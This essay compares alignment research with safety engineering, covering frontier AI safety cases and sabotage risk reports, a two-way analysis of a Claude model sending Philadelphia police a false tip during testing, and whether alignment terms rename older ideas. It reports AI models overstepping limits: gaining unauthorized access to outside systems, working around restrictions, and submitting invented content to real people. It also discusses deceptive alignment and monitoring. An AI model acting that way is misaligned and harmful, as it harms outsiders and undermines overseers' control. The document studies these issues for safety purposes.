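Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that alignment researchers have adopted the idea of a safety case without enough of the engineering practice behind it. Engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system, and they maintain the case until the system is retired. In much of the alignment literature, researchers instead ask whether a finished model is safe to release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan contrast this with aviation, where engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Tests such as firing birds at an engine are only one part of the safety argument.

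If AI developers are using a different method from the one used in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, "safety case" is another term, like "red teaming", that alignment and system safety engineering use differently. This would also weaken the reason for borrowing it, since early papers on frontier AI safety cases justify the idea by its use in those industries.

In the hospital example, an earlier start could add a second kind of evidence for G-3, which depends on 3,000 tests and the assumption that the system behaves the same way on the ward. The medical company could keep records showing that it deliberately balanced its training data, so that severe cases were as common without a doctor as with one. These records wouldn't prove what the model had learned, but they would support G-3 without depending on how the system behaves in tests, so the two kinds of evidence would be less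 likely to be wrong for the same reason.

This criticism fits some of the work better than the rest. Clymer and colleagues focus on release decisions but also recommend that auditors keep checking whether a case holds and withdraw approval if it doesn't. Buhl and colleagues' main evidence comes from how the developer trains the agent, and that training continues during use. Their document is also a sketch meant to identify missing research, so it could not include development records from a real system. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, explains that the UK AI Security Institute uses such sketches to divide a broad safety claim into problems that researchers can study in parallel.

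Feakins and colleagues also object to Clymer and colleagues' recommendation that reviewers read the safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. They point out that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither point shows that reading both is a bad idea. A reviewer who sees only the developer's argument could easily miss what it leaves out.

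### Their own case for deceptive alignment

Feakins and colleagues illustrate their alternative with a GSN safety case for a frontier model. The top goal is that the system does not lead to a catastrophic impact in its operating context. The argument covers two hazardous events, deceptive alignment and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the developer must show sufficient controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

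For deceptive alignment, the diagram in Feakins and colleagues' published version includes these supporting claims:

- Training through debate, or by supervising the model's reasoning process, has made its stated reasoning more faithful to its actual reasoning.
- Examining the model's internals has improved the developer's understanding of its situational awareness. The evidence would be that fewer than "X%" of examples show such awareness.
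- Oversight by another model has limited deceptive behavior.
- Monitoring after release detects unfaithful reasoning, with "X%" accuracy compared with human reviewers.

This safety case improves on one that relies only on a final round of tests. The second claim would be especially useful because it addresses the assumption that the model behaves normally during testing. The case can also account for problems that appear only after release.

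The safety case from Feakins and colleagues uses placeholders for evidence, and filling them in would not be enough. Showing that reasoning has become 20 percent more faithful does not show that the risk is "sufficiently controlled", because the diagram does not specify how faithful the reasoning needs to be. Better understanding of a model is a control only if someone acts on it. And if the model can fool human reviewers, a monitor that agrees with them will miss the same deception. Feakins and colleagues present the case as an illustration to build on, so it is fairer to judge its structure than its evidence. The structure spreads the controls over the model's life, but each stage still needs convincing evidence.

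### What alignment researchers say in reply

*Safety Cases* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that safety cases can help developers demonstrate safety to decision-makers and keep their Frontier AI Safety Commitments. It acknowledges open questions about method and implementation. In a later critique, Feakins and colleagues credit the paper with discussing steps during development but find the discussion too brief. They also object to its idea of a separate "pretraining safety case", because dividing the case could hide how the stages of development affect each other.

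That objection needs qualifying, because the BIG argument, which Habli also co-wrote, is divided into parts too. A separate case for the first stage of training does no harm if someone connects it to the rest, and it could make developers start earlier, as the critics want.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) partly explains the difference from engineering practice. Frontier models are opaque and have open-ended uses, so it is hard to predict whether and how they will cause harm. An engineer can often explain why a thicker engine casing makes an aircraft safer, but an AI developer may not know how a change in training data affected a model until it is ready to test. Evidence from development is therefore weaker for AI, but developers should still collect it. The paper also calls for research on when and how to update safety cases after release.

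In *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that companies should publish a *risk report*, which gathers the evidence both for and against danger, rather than a safety case. He gives two main reasons. People who have to write a safety case will look for reasons to call the model safe, and if they can't find any, the company will probably go ahead anyway.

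Greenblatt takes seriously the objection that, without safety cases, the burden of proof may shift and developers may treat "there's no compelling evidence for risks" as a reason to go ahead. This is dangerous when evidence is scarce and the company controls most of it. He agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but expects that demanding safety cases will mostly produce bad ones. He wants developers to admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety, and perhaps to include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticize.

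Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already involves gathering evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's criticism applies to the alignment version. This answers only part of the criticism, because engineers' own safety cases can also turn into paperwork that does little for safety. The review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 warned of this. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge critics who say there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Starting a safety case early gives people more chances to find problems, but they also need a reviewer who can reject the case.

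### How developers use safety cases now

Anthropic made the first serious attempt at a misalignment safety case for a real frontier model, Claude Opus 4. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), written by an Anthropic researcher, describes the resulting report, which was about 60 pages long and took six months. Anthropic called it a "sabotage risk report" because "safety case" implies more rigor than the field has achieved.

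The team had planned three largely independent arguments, which match Clymer and colleagues' first three types, but none was strong enough by itself:

- *Inability:* Without monitoring, the model could already do "a lot of quite scary things".
- *Trustworthiness:* Bowman was fairly convinced that the model had no hidden hostile goals, but the team couldn't rule out rare lapses.
- *Control:* No frontier developer had all the monitoring infrastructure that a convincing argument would need.

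The team instead listed nine pathways to catastrophic harm, such as the model tampering with safety research or stealing a copy of itself. For each pathway, they combined the relevant evidence into an argument that the risk was low. An internal team and METR, an independent nonprofit, reviewed the work. Both disagreed with some details but accepted the conclusion.

The team spent much of its effort asking who would notice strange behavior, whom they would tell and how fast anyone would respond. In the process, it found that two or three of the pathways depended on a file-permissions problem that nobody had been tracking. This is good evidence that writing such a case can improve safety. The report came out about six months after the model's release, which supports Feakins and colleagues' complaint about timing.

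Anthropic's earlier policy required an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model reached a certain level of ability in AI research. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that level, but said that it was becoming harder to rule the level out with confidence. It published a sabotage risk report anyway. Later that month it rewrote the policy to require regular Risk Reports, which are due every three to six months according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

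Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still recommends that developers of sufficiently capable and trusted systems make "a strong argument" that those systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation but doesn't guarantee it, partly because AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It does commit to describing its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk.

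Anthropic's first Risk Report under the new policy covers a few especially prominent catastrophic risks. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an outside review, proposes adding a "Risks Not Considered" section to explain the omissions. This would at least show readers what the report does not cover.

Google DeepMind has committed to producing safety cases for future models that cross its capability thresholds. OpenAI uses similar documents. Its *Preparedness Framework v2* forbids releasing a model with "High" capability until the company has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) also published a document explaining how its practices fit California's AI law and the European code of practice.

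## Describing one incident in both vocabularies

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites. In one case, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. An alignment researcher and an accident analyst would describe this event quite differently.

### What happened

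The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, it filled in a form on the police department's page for unsolved murders, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). It claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. The page contained no description of the killer, and the model left the name and contact fields empty, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting "anything destructive", but not submitting forms in general.

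The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic found it on September 28, after 72 days. The police say they heard about it nine days later, on October 7, while Anthropic says it was October 8. The police then found the tip in the website's records, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the delay unacceptable.

Nearly everything known about the model's side of the event comes from Anthropic. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company did not disclose how many incidents it found or how many transcripts (records of a model's actions) it reviewed. Outsiders therefore can't tell how common such behavior is.

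### The alignment researcher's account

An alignment researcher would start with what the model was pursuing. Anthropic says Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task" and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. The details support this, since someone trying to fool detectives would be unlikely to ask for a call without leaving a phone number, and the model had nothing obvious to gain from a false lead. Anthropic adds that its view may change with further analysis.

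It is harder to say whether the model knew that the tip was unwanted. There are at least three possibilities:

- It took the form for part of an exercise and did not expect anyone to read the tip.
- It recognized the form as real but understood "destructive" narrowly, as deleting or breaking something.
- It recognized that nobody would want the tip sent, and sent it anyway to finish the task.

The first explanation is a mistake about the situation, the second is a gap in the instructions, and only the third is clearly misalignment. A researcher could try to tell them apart by replaying the transcript many times with one detail changed, such as adding that detectives read every tip or adding a rule against submitting forms. If the model still sent the tip after learning that detectives would read it, the first explanation would look much weaker.

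Anthropic used this method on more serious cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that this was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions, so a mistaken belief was not the whole explanation. The result may not carry over to Haiku 4.5, which is a different model and had a much more innocent task, but it is a good reason to run the experiment.

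Finally, the researcher would ask what training might change. New training examples could reward the model for filling in a form and then stopping to ask before it sends anything untrue to a real person. They should also include forms that the model ought to submit, because an assistant that never submits forms can't book a dentist's appointment. The examples must cover more than police tips, since Anthropic also disclosed a case in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping first. The company says it is modifying its training to make further misbehavior less likely.

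Anthropic describes most of the behaviors in its report as "persistence", meaning that a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. The false tip doesn't fit this description well, because nothing was blocking the model. It looks more like a specification error, although the ban on destructive submissions almost covered it.

### The accident analyst's account

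CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is Leveson's method for investigating accidents. Like STPA, it is built on STAMP, but analysts use it after something has gone wrong. They identify the losses, the hazards and the safety constraints that failed, and draw the control structure. Then they ask why each controller's actions made sense at the time, given its process model and feedback. They also look for weaknesses in the whole structure, such as poor communication, before recommending changes. The aim is to explain the accident rather than assign blame, so an investigation would start from "the model misbehaved" and look for the reasons.

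Whether a loss occurred depends on what the stakeholders count as one. If they count only a misdirected investigation or distress to a victim's family, this was a near miss, but if they count false statements in police records, there was a loss. Anthropic's judgment that the impact was minimal fits the first definition better, and the police department's anger fits the second. CAST works for near misses too, so the analyst would continue either way.

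The hazard is that content invented for a test can reach outsiders who may act on it. The analyst could write three constraints against it:

- C-1: Content invented for a test must not reach anyone who has not agreed to take part.
- C-2: If it does, the company must find out before anyone is likely to act on it.
- C-3: The company must then warn the recipient in time to discard it.

None of the safeguards worked. The tip went to spam, for reasons the police have not explained, so it did not reach detectives. Anthropic had no control over this and could not have relied on it, so an analyst would not count it as a safeguard.

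The next table covers the controllers one by one. The process models are inferences from what each controller did, whereas a real investigator would interview the people involved.

| Controller | What it did | Probable process model | Missing or late feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Submitted an invented tip | Submitting the form completes the example | Apparently no warning that police would receive the tip |
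| People who set up the task | Let the model act on random live pages, with a list of forbidden actions | The list covers the harmful things the model might do | No prompt report of the forms it submitted |
| People who reviewed transcripts | Searched cybersecurity tests first | The worst incidents will be in those tests | No sign of the tip until September 28 |
| Anthropic's managers | Allowed tests on the live internet | Routine web tasks carry little risk | No warning for 72 days |
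| Police staff who handle tips | Took no action on the tip | The message is ordinary spam, if they saw it at all | No word from Anthropic for 81 days |

The first row largely overlaps with the alignment account. The other four are about people an alignment researcher would have little reason to mention.

The 72 days before detection have a fairly clear explanation. Anthropic's review of transcripts began in July with cybersecurity tests, and when the company widened the search, it still looked for severe incidents before milder ones. By September 9, Anthropic had scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude had reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. C-2 requires detection within hours because a detective might act on a false tip the next morning. A search like this can't meet that requirement, although starting with the worst cases is sensible when searching old records.

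Anthropic has also built a faster alarm, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It uses a classifier, a program that sorts a model's actions as they happen, to detect attempts to probe or escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. If the classifier finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. This would help against a repeat of the cybersecurity incidents. It would probably have missed the false tip, because the task required internet access and the model used a public form in the ordinary way.

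Anthropic took a further nine days to tell the police, which is harder to justify. It says it shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete, but an analyst would ask why the review had to come first. The police needed only the tip's text, the website and the time to discard it, and the explanation could have followed. The wait probably did no harm, since the tip was already in spam, but Anthropic had no obvious way to know that before it contacted the police.

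### The two accounts compared

| | Alignment account | CAST account |
|---|---|---|
| Central question | Why did the model send the tip? | Why could the tip reach the police and stay there unexplained for 81 days? |
| Main failure | The model mistook its situation, misread its instructions or put the task first | Nobody enforced the three constraints |
| No rule against submitting forms | Makes it harder to judge what the model knew | Leaves a gap in a control that people relied on |
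| The spam folder | Has no bearing on the model's goals | Kept the tip from detectives by luck |
| The delay | Has no bearing on the model's goals | Consists of two failures, one in detection and one in reporting |
| Best further evidence | Replays with changed details | Interviews, and records of who knew what and when |

The accounts overlap on whether the model knew what it was doing, which an engineer would treat as a question about its process model. The usual remedy is better information, which here would mean telling the model which forms are live. The replay of the cybersecurity incident suggests that this may not be enough, because a model with better information can still do the wrong thing. An analyst needs alignment research to find out whether it will. But even a perfect explanation of the model's behavior might not help anyone discover the next false tip sooner.

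### Corrective actions and what Anthropic did

In the list below, "CAST only" means that an action does not follow from asking about the model's goals and training. Many alignment researchers would also support containment and monitoring, which the control arguments in their safety cases depend on.

| Corrective action | Which account yields it | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model not to send invented statements to real people | Alignment only | It is modifying its training to reduce misbehavior in general |
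| Replay the case to find out why the model acted as it did | Alignment only | It did this for a cybersecurity incident and says its analysis of the newer cases may change |
| Spell out which sites and actions each task allows | Both | It acknowledges that clearer tasks might have prevented some cases |
| Run such tests offline or on copies of websites | CAST only | It switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations, and moved some public ones offline or stopped them |
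| Block harmful submissions before they go out | CAST only | It built tools that blocked every case in the report when tested |
| Set a time limit for detection and test it with planted cases | CAST only | It is reviewing more transcripts, and will keep internet access off until monitoring reliably catches such behavior |
| Warn the recipient first and finish the analysis later | CAST only | It told the police after its technical review |
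| Get website owners' agreement before testing on their sites | CAST only | It notified the affected government agencies afterwards |

Clearer instructions are the easiest of these remedies, but they have limits. According to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic says it relies on several layers of defense because people give models ambiguous tasks in everyday use. This seems right. A rule against submitting forms would have prevented the false tip, but the people who wrote the list of forbidden actions had tried to cover everything that mattered and still left this rule out.

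Anthropic published its report under the heading "Alignment", but its most immediate measures are the ones an accident analyst would recommend. The company also concedes that it can't yet rely on alignment training alone. Its response is weakest on reporting. The police asked for safeguards against incidents that affect city systems without the city's knowledge, and better training or blocking tools would not ensure that the city learns about the incidents that still get through.

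The blocking tools' success is encouraging but limited evidence, because Anthropic tested them on cases it already knew about. An engineer would want to see the tools catch new cases, such as a false complaint to a restaurant inspector, before restoring internet access.

Switching off internet access also protects outsiders only from Anthropic's own evaluations. Anthropic sells Haiku 4.5 to businesses and developers, as Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) mentions, and these customers' AI agents may need to fill in real forms. Anthropic can't decide how carefully each customer supervises its agents, but better training would improve the model's behavior wherever customers use it. This is a good reason to treat the alignment account as more than a detail of the engineering one.

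The two kinds of remedy also work well together. Suppose, for illustration, that a model sent one false tip a week. With a delay of 81 days, it would send about 12 before the police heard of the first. Training that prevented nine in ten would reduce this to about one. Cutting the delay to two days instead would leave an average of 0.3 further tips in that time, and doing both would leave 0.03. In this example, faster detection prevents more of the later tips than training does, but it would not help the first recipient, who may already have acted on the tip.

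Outsiders can't fully check either account. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, a former head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but said it underlined the need for independent verification, Bot Mutiny reports. Anthropic has prepared transcripts from its cybersecurity tests to share with METR, the nonprofit that reviewed its first sabotage risk report. For the false tip, an outside investigator would need the transcript to check the alignment account, and interviews with Anthropic's staff and the police to check the system safety account.

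## Judging the charge that alignment reinvented or neglected safety engineering

Critics of alignment research often charge both that the field renamed problems engineers already understood and that it ignored methods that would have helped. These charges need different evidence, because a field can use old methods under new names. It can also adopt an old term without the practice behind it, as Feakins and colleagues say happened with safety cases.

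### The critics' case

The bluntest critic is Joshua Achiam, who was an OpenAI researcher in 2021 and later became the company's Head of Mission Alignment. Writing on Twitter that year about people who worry that AI could destroy humanity, Achiam counted their "wholesale rejection of safety best practices from other fields" among the dumbest mistakes that clever people have ever made. In 2022 Achiam urged the field to "sit down and actually write a damn specification", hundreds of pages long, with specific behaviors and error tolerances for each area of use.

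Both remarks appear in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a reply by the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes. He doubts that anyone could write such a document for an AI that founds and runs companies. A commenter on the reply points out that AI companies already write giant specifications for their chatbots and keep expanding them. The companies have therefore moved toward what Achiam wanted, at least for today's products.

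In 2026, a practising safety engineer who also works on existential risk from AI charged alignment with both reinventing and neglecting safety engineering. Engineers who certify autonomous machines routinely ask how a machine would fail if it took their instructions in the dumbest or narrowest way. The engineer considers this the same problem as specification gaming, differing mostly in language. The engineer also complained that AI companies rely on benchmarks, red teaming and published policies without deciding who can halt a release and what evidence a release requires.

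In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argues that the first International AI Safety Report treats safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs, and so confuses safety with the reliability of a model. A reliable model can still do harm, as when an accurate face-recognition system helps someone persecute a minority. A weather model can also be wrong without endangering a flight, because pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes.

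Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Safety requirements come from a particular use, Dobbe argues, so nobody can state them for a model meant for every use. Dobbe also cites Leveson's "curse of flexibility". Software has no physical limits like those of steel, so developers keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands what the program should do. Dobbe would therefore use a simpler, purpose-built system, or no AI, for many safety-critical jobs.

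This is good advice for a hospital that only needs an alarm for low blood pressure. The word "oxymoron" is also a fair objection to labeling a model "safe". But the advice is less useful for a general-purpose model that thousands of organizations already use. If that model has learned a bad goal, the same flaw may appear in all of those organizations, and the developer is best placed to find it. Dobbe credits the International AI Safety Report with recommending system safety approaches, but notes that its executive summary omits the recommendation.

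Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make the neglect charge more broadly in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They say people worried about AI often assume it is so alien that safety "must be reinvented from scratch". In their view, most AI safety research is either an attempt to improve components or a ritual, such as a model audit, performed without asking whether it reduces risk.

### Accidents the alignment vocabulary half describes

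*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) gave the field much of its vocabulary. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of the earlier paper's problems with real cases.

The paper illustrates "safe exploration", learning by trial without doing damage along the way, with two car crashes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The car had failed to identify a person crossing outside a crosswalk. But Uber's managers also rarely used the means they had to review drivers' behavior, and federal investigators criticized the company's "inadequate safety culture". In the other crash, in Florida in May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot did not distinguish a white truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system but relied on it too much to be ready to intervene.

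Their example of the scalable oversight problem is IBM's Watson, on which a Houston cancer center spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so Watson learned from guidelines and journal articles. Then regulators approved a new cancer drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors' guidelines changed, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The project ended before any physician trusted it with actual patients.

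Raji and Dobbe conclude that alignment vocabulary covers part of what went wrong but draws attention to what the designer controls, such as the reward and the training environment. In the car crashes, the more useful findings were about managers and drivers. This is strong evidence that analyzing deployed AI requires more than alignment terms.

Raji and Dobbe's paper is weaker evidence that the terms are redundant, because they sometimes stretch the terms' meanings. They use "safe interruptibility" for the Tesla driver's ability to take over, but Orseau and Armstrong introduced the term in 2016 to mean that a learning system should not learn to avoid or seek interruptions. Raji and Dobbe also compare the distracted Uber driver with "absent supervision", a 2017 term for a test of whether a system behaves differently when its supervisor is away. A hospital could have both problems on the same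 night if a doctor stops checking because the AI system is usually right and the system cuts corners because no doctor is there. Better staffing rules address the doctor's behavior, but someone also has to test and retrain the system.

### Which terms came later, and what they added

If alignment merely renamed old ideas, each engineering idea should be older than the matching alignment term, and the term should add nothing to it. The years below mark an early or influential use, because few ideas can be dated to a single year.

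| Alignment term | Nearest engineering idea | What the later term added |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects (2016) | Hazards, which a US military standard covered in 1969 | Little, apart from the aim of building a system that avoids harms nobody listed |
| Scalable oversight (2016) | Overreliance on automation, the subject of a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley | At first the cost of checking, and later work that the supervisor cannot judge |
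| Reward hacking (2016) | Unclear software requirements, which Leveson discussed in 1995 | An optimizer that searches for the gaps |
| Corrigibility (2015) | Emergency shutdown, which the first nuclear reactor had in 1942 | The system's own readiness to accept the stop |
| Goal misgeneralization (2022) | "Bursting" in adaptive controllers, which engineers met in the 1970s and 1980s | A system that stays capable while it pursues the wrong goal |
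| Deceptive alignment (2019) | A controller's false process model, which Leveson described in a 2011 book | A system that causes the false belief to serve its own goal |

Bursting is the least known of these engineering ideas and perhaps the closest to modern AI. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes it in adaptive controllers, which estimate the properties of the machine they run and adjust themselves accordingly. Such a controller could work smoothly for a long time, burst into oscillation and then settle down again. During the smooth period, its inputs varied too little to keep the estimates accurate, so the estimates drifted. The oscillation supplied more varied data, and the estimates recovered.

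For example, suppose the right setting is 4 × speed + 1 × load, and for weeks the load is always twice the speed. The rule 2 × speed + 2 × load then fits just as well. At speed 1 and load 2, both rules give 6. When the load jumps to 5 at the same speed, the right setting is 9, but the second rule gives 12.

The CoinRun player faced the same ambiguity, because every training level had the coin at the far end. Engineers had known for decades that a learning controller needs varied data. But a bursting controller visibly oscillates, whereas the CoinRun player ran and jumped skilfully past the coin, so someone watching for clumsy behavior would have missed the fault. "Goal misgeneralization" is a useful name for this difference.

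Scalable oversight has changed since 2016. Raji and Dobbe describe the original problem as one in which failures are so rare, or the objective so vague, that frequent evaluation costs too much. A factory that can afford to inspect only one part in fifty has a similar problem, so the renaming charge is fairly strong here. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe the later aim as supervising models whose knowledge or abilities exceed the supervisor's, whereas factory inspectors do not usually face parts that no inspector could judge.

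The charge is strongest for negative side effects. The standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. Engineers would call the broken vase a loss and look for the hazard that leads to it. Williams and Yampolskiy point out that real environments contain too many kinds of things a robot could damage for a designer to penalize damage to each one. Alignment researchers hoped to build systems that avoid such damage without a list of what to protect, which is a new research aim but didn't require a new name for the harm.

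Sometimes the two vocabularies lead to the same fix. Kroll and colleagues describe an American health program that used past spending to measure how ill patients were. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. Kroll and colleagues call this poor risk perception, and an alignment researcher would call it a misspecified objective. Either description should lead a developer to compare spending with direct measures of illness.

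In all six rows of the table, the engineering idea is older than the alignment term, so alignment researchers cannot claim to have discovered these problems from scratch. But four of the six terms add something about learned systems that changes what an engineer should test. The choice of terms also favors the critics, because every term in the table has a close engineering counterpart. "Exploration hacking", in which a system manipulates its own training, would be much harder to match to an engineering term.

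### The record of borrowing

The phrase "wholesale rejection" was too strong even in 2021. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list more than a dozen works that treat AI safety as continuous with safety engineering, the oldest from 1995 and one by Yampolskiy and Fox from 2013. So the idea was available, though many alignment researchers may not have read these works.

Williams and Yampolskiy went beyond recommending the idea and built a worksheet for applying it. Their April 2021 guide draws partly on research into organizations that avoid major accidents for long periods and on normal accident theory, Charles Perrow's 1984 argument that complex, tightly connected systems will inevitably have accidents their operators cannot comprehend. An analyst lists everything an AI system's output can affect and, for each item, records how soon the effect arrives, how well people can observe the system, how often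 anyone checks it, and how easily they could correct a failure. The analyst also scores how tightly the AI is connected to other components and how complex those interactions are.

For the hospital, the analyst might score correctability 4 out of 5 while a full night shift can take over from the AI system. If managers then cut the shift, the score might fall to 1 even though the software hasn't changed. This scoring is a method rather than new vocabulary, and it draws attention to staffing, which a test of the model would not cover.

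One of the guide's scores does not transfer well to AI. It measures the energy in a system, which makes sense for a chemical plant, but the guide classes computers as low-energy systems. An AI agent that can send messages or move money could do great harm with very little energy. The guide partly compensates with a question about how much damage a human adversary could do with control of the AI component.

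The forum post *What if we approach AI safety like a technical engineering safety problem* (2022) relies more on analogy. Its author, who knew a little about safety in the oil and gas industry, matched six engineering tools to AI safety. One is the *bow-tie diagram*, which puts an unwanted event in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with barriers on both sides. For AI, the diagram prompts questions such as whether an off switch exists and how likely it is to work.

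Another tool in the post, *change management*, requires people from several disciplines to review a change before anyone makes it. This looks especially useful for AI, because developers often change a model's training data or size, and either may change its behavior in unintended ways. But the author doubted the whole exercise, because the tools might suit only predictable AI systems, might distract researchers from the hardest part of alignment, and rely on people having time to learn from smaller accidents. The post raises good questions but does not analyze any particular system.

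Later AI safety papers and teaching materials drew on safety engineering. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns against looking for a single "root cause" and asks researchers to consider indirect factors such as safety culture. According to *Summary of ML Safety Course*, students learned FMEA, the bow-tie model and the "Swiss cheese" model of layered safeguards with holes in them. They also learned that all three assume accidents follow a simple chain of causes, before studying STAMP. *Engineering a safer world*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends Leveson's book of the same name. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) covers FMEA and normal accident theory.

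The fullest treatment is in Hendrycks's 2024 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, which has a chapter on safety engineering and presents AI safety as a special case of it. The chapter also advises readers to talk about reducing risk rather than "solving" alignment, because risk never reaches zero. Kroll and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Hendrycks and others as an example of the belief that safety must start from scratch. The 2024 chapter is hard to reconcile with that belief, since it refers readers to Leveson and Perrow.

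But borrowed words can change meaning. The textbook defines a hazard as a source of danger and gives a rapidly changing environment as an example for AI. Workplace safety commonly uses the word this way, as when a loose cable is called a hazard. Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that its designers can do something about. A student of the textbook might begin the hospital analysis with "patients differ from those in the training data". Leveson would begin with "a patient is severely ill and no doctor knows", and treat the unfamiliar patients as one possible cause. The student could easily miss other causes, such as the broken pager.

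### Whether methods followed the words

By 2025 researchers were applying safety engineers' methods to AI. Mylius used STPA on a hypothetical AI agent inside a company, and Carlucci and colleagues later applied STPA and two companion methods to a generic AI developer. Neither study could show a real company changing its product as a result. The clearest practical effect came from Anthropic's work on a misalignment safety case, which uncovered a file-permissions problem nobody had been tracking.

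The charge that alignment researchers neglect safety engineering is partly right about what they do, though it is out of date to claim that they haven't heard of the field. Neglect is a serious fault only if the methods would have helped, and Mylius's comparison is only weak evidence that STPA does.

The charge is most convincing when it concerns organizations. Kroll and colleagues recommend senior staff responsible for safety, rewards for "curmudgeons" who habitually doubt good news, serious study of near misses, and records that link each requirement to a responsible person. They cite Boeing, which argued that a subsystem was safe for the 737 MAX because it had worked on a military tanker, although the two versions differed in important ways. An AI developer that relies on a model's good record in one product to justify using it in another could make the same mistake.

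AI companies have visible gaps of this kind. Carlucci and colleagues found four safety duties with no named owner in public documents, and the Philadelphia police did not hear about a false tip for 81 days. Preventing these problems did not require a new theory of machine goals.

### What safety engineers underrate

The practising engineer who complained about AI companies also wrote that many fellow safety professionals assume existing frameworks will transfer cleanly to alignment, and that many refuse to see AI risk as a problem at all. This is one person's experience rather than a survey, but Kroll and colleagues provide an example. They refuse to treat AI itself as the disaster or to ask about technology that nobody has built yet, and they object most when this distracts from how harm arises in real systems.

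The critics' worry about distraction is reasonable, since a hospital that spends its safety budget on superintelligence may have no money left to repair its pagers. But refusing to study future systems fits poorly with the history of system safety. Engineers on the Minuteman missile program drew fault trees for failures that had not happened yet.

Raji and Dobbe similarly want researchers to validate safety problems against real cases. Doing so would have helped with the Uber crash, where evidence about drivers and managers mattered more than a theory of exploration. But real cases cannot be the only test, because a first catastrophe has no earlier cases to study.

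Classing alignment research as work on component performance is also a subtler mistake. Kroll and colleagues are right that a well-behaved model does not make a system safe, but an engineer who treats the model as one more component may expect it to fail the way components do. Their own account of safety science advises investigators to assume that the people in a system are acting in good faith. A strategically deceptive AI system would not deserve that assumption, and better communication between departments would not be enough to reveal the deception.

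### What two vocabularies cost, and what they may gain

The difference in vocabulary makes people in both fields miss relevant work. A researcher who searches for "scalable oversight" will not find the 1997 review of how people misuse automation, although it bears directly on whether a doctor will keep checking an AI system's decisions. A hospital engineer who searches for "requirements errors" may never learn how far a trained system can exploit a bad requirement.

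Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a field's boundaries also influence what its members read, whom they work with and whom governments consult as experts. If officials think of AI safety as a branch of machine learning, they may not consult anyone who has investigated a plane crash. Khlaaf adds that treating alignment as safety has let developers avoid responsibility for harm by pointing out that a system does what it was intended to do.

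A separate vocabulary can also keep engineers from applying familiar but inadequate remedies to new problems. An engineer who hears of a "false process model" may simply order more tests. The term "deceptive alignment" includes the possibility that the system will pass those tests on purpose. Keeping alignment a distinct field also leaves room for the philosophical and policy work that Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to preserve.

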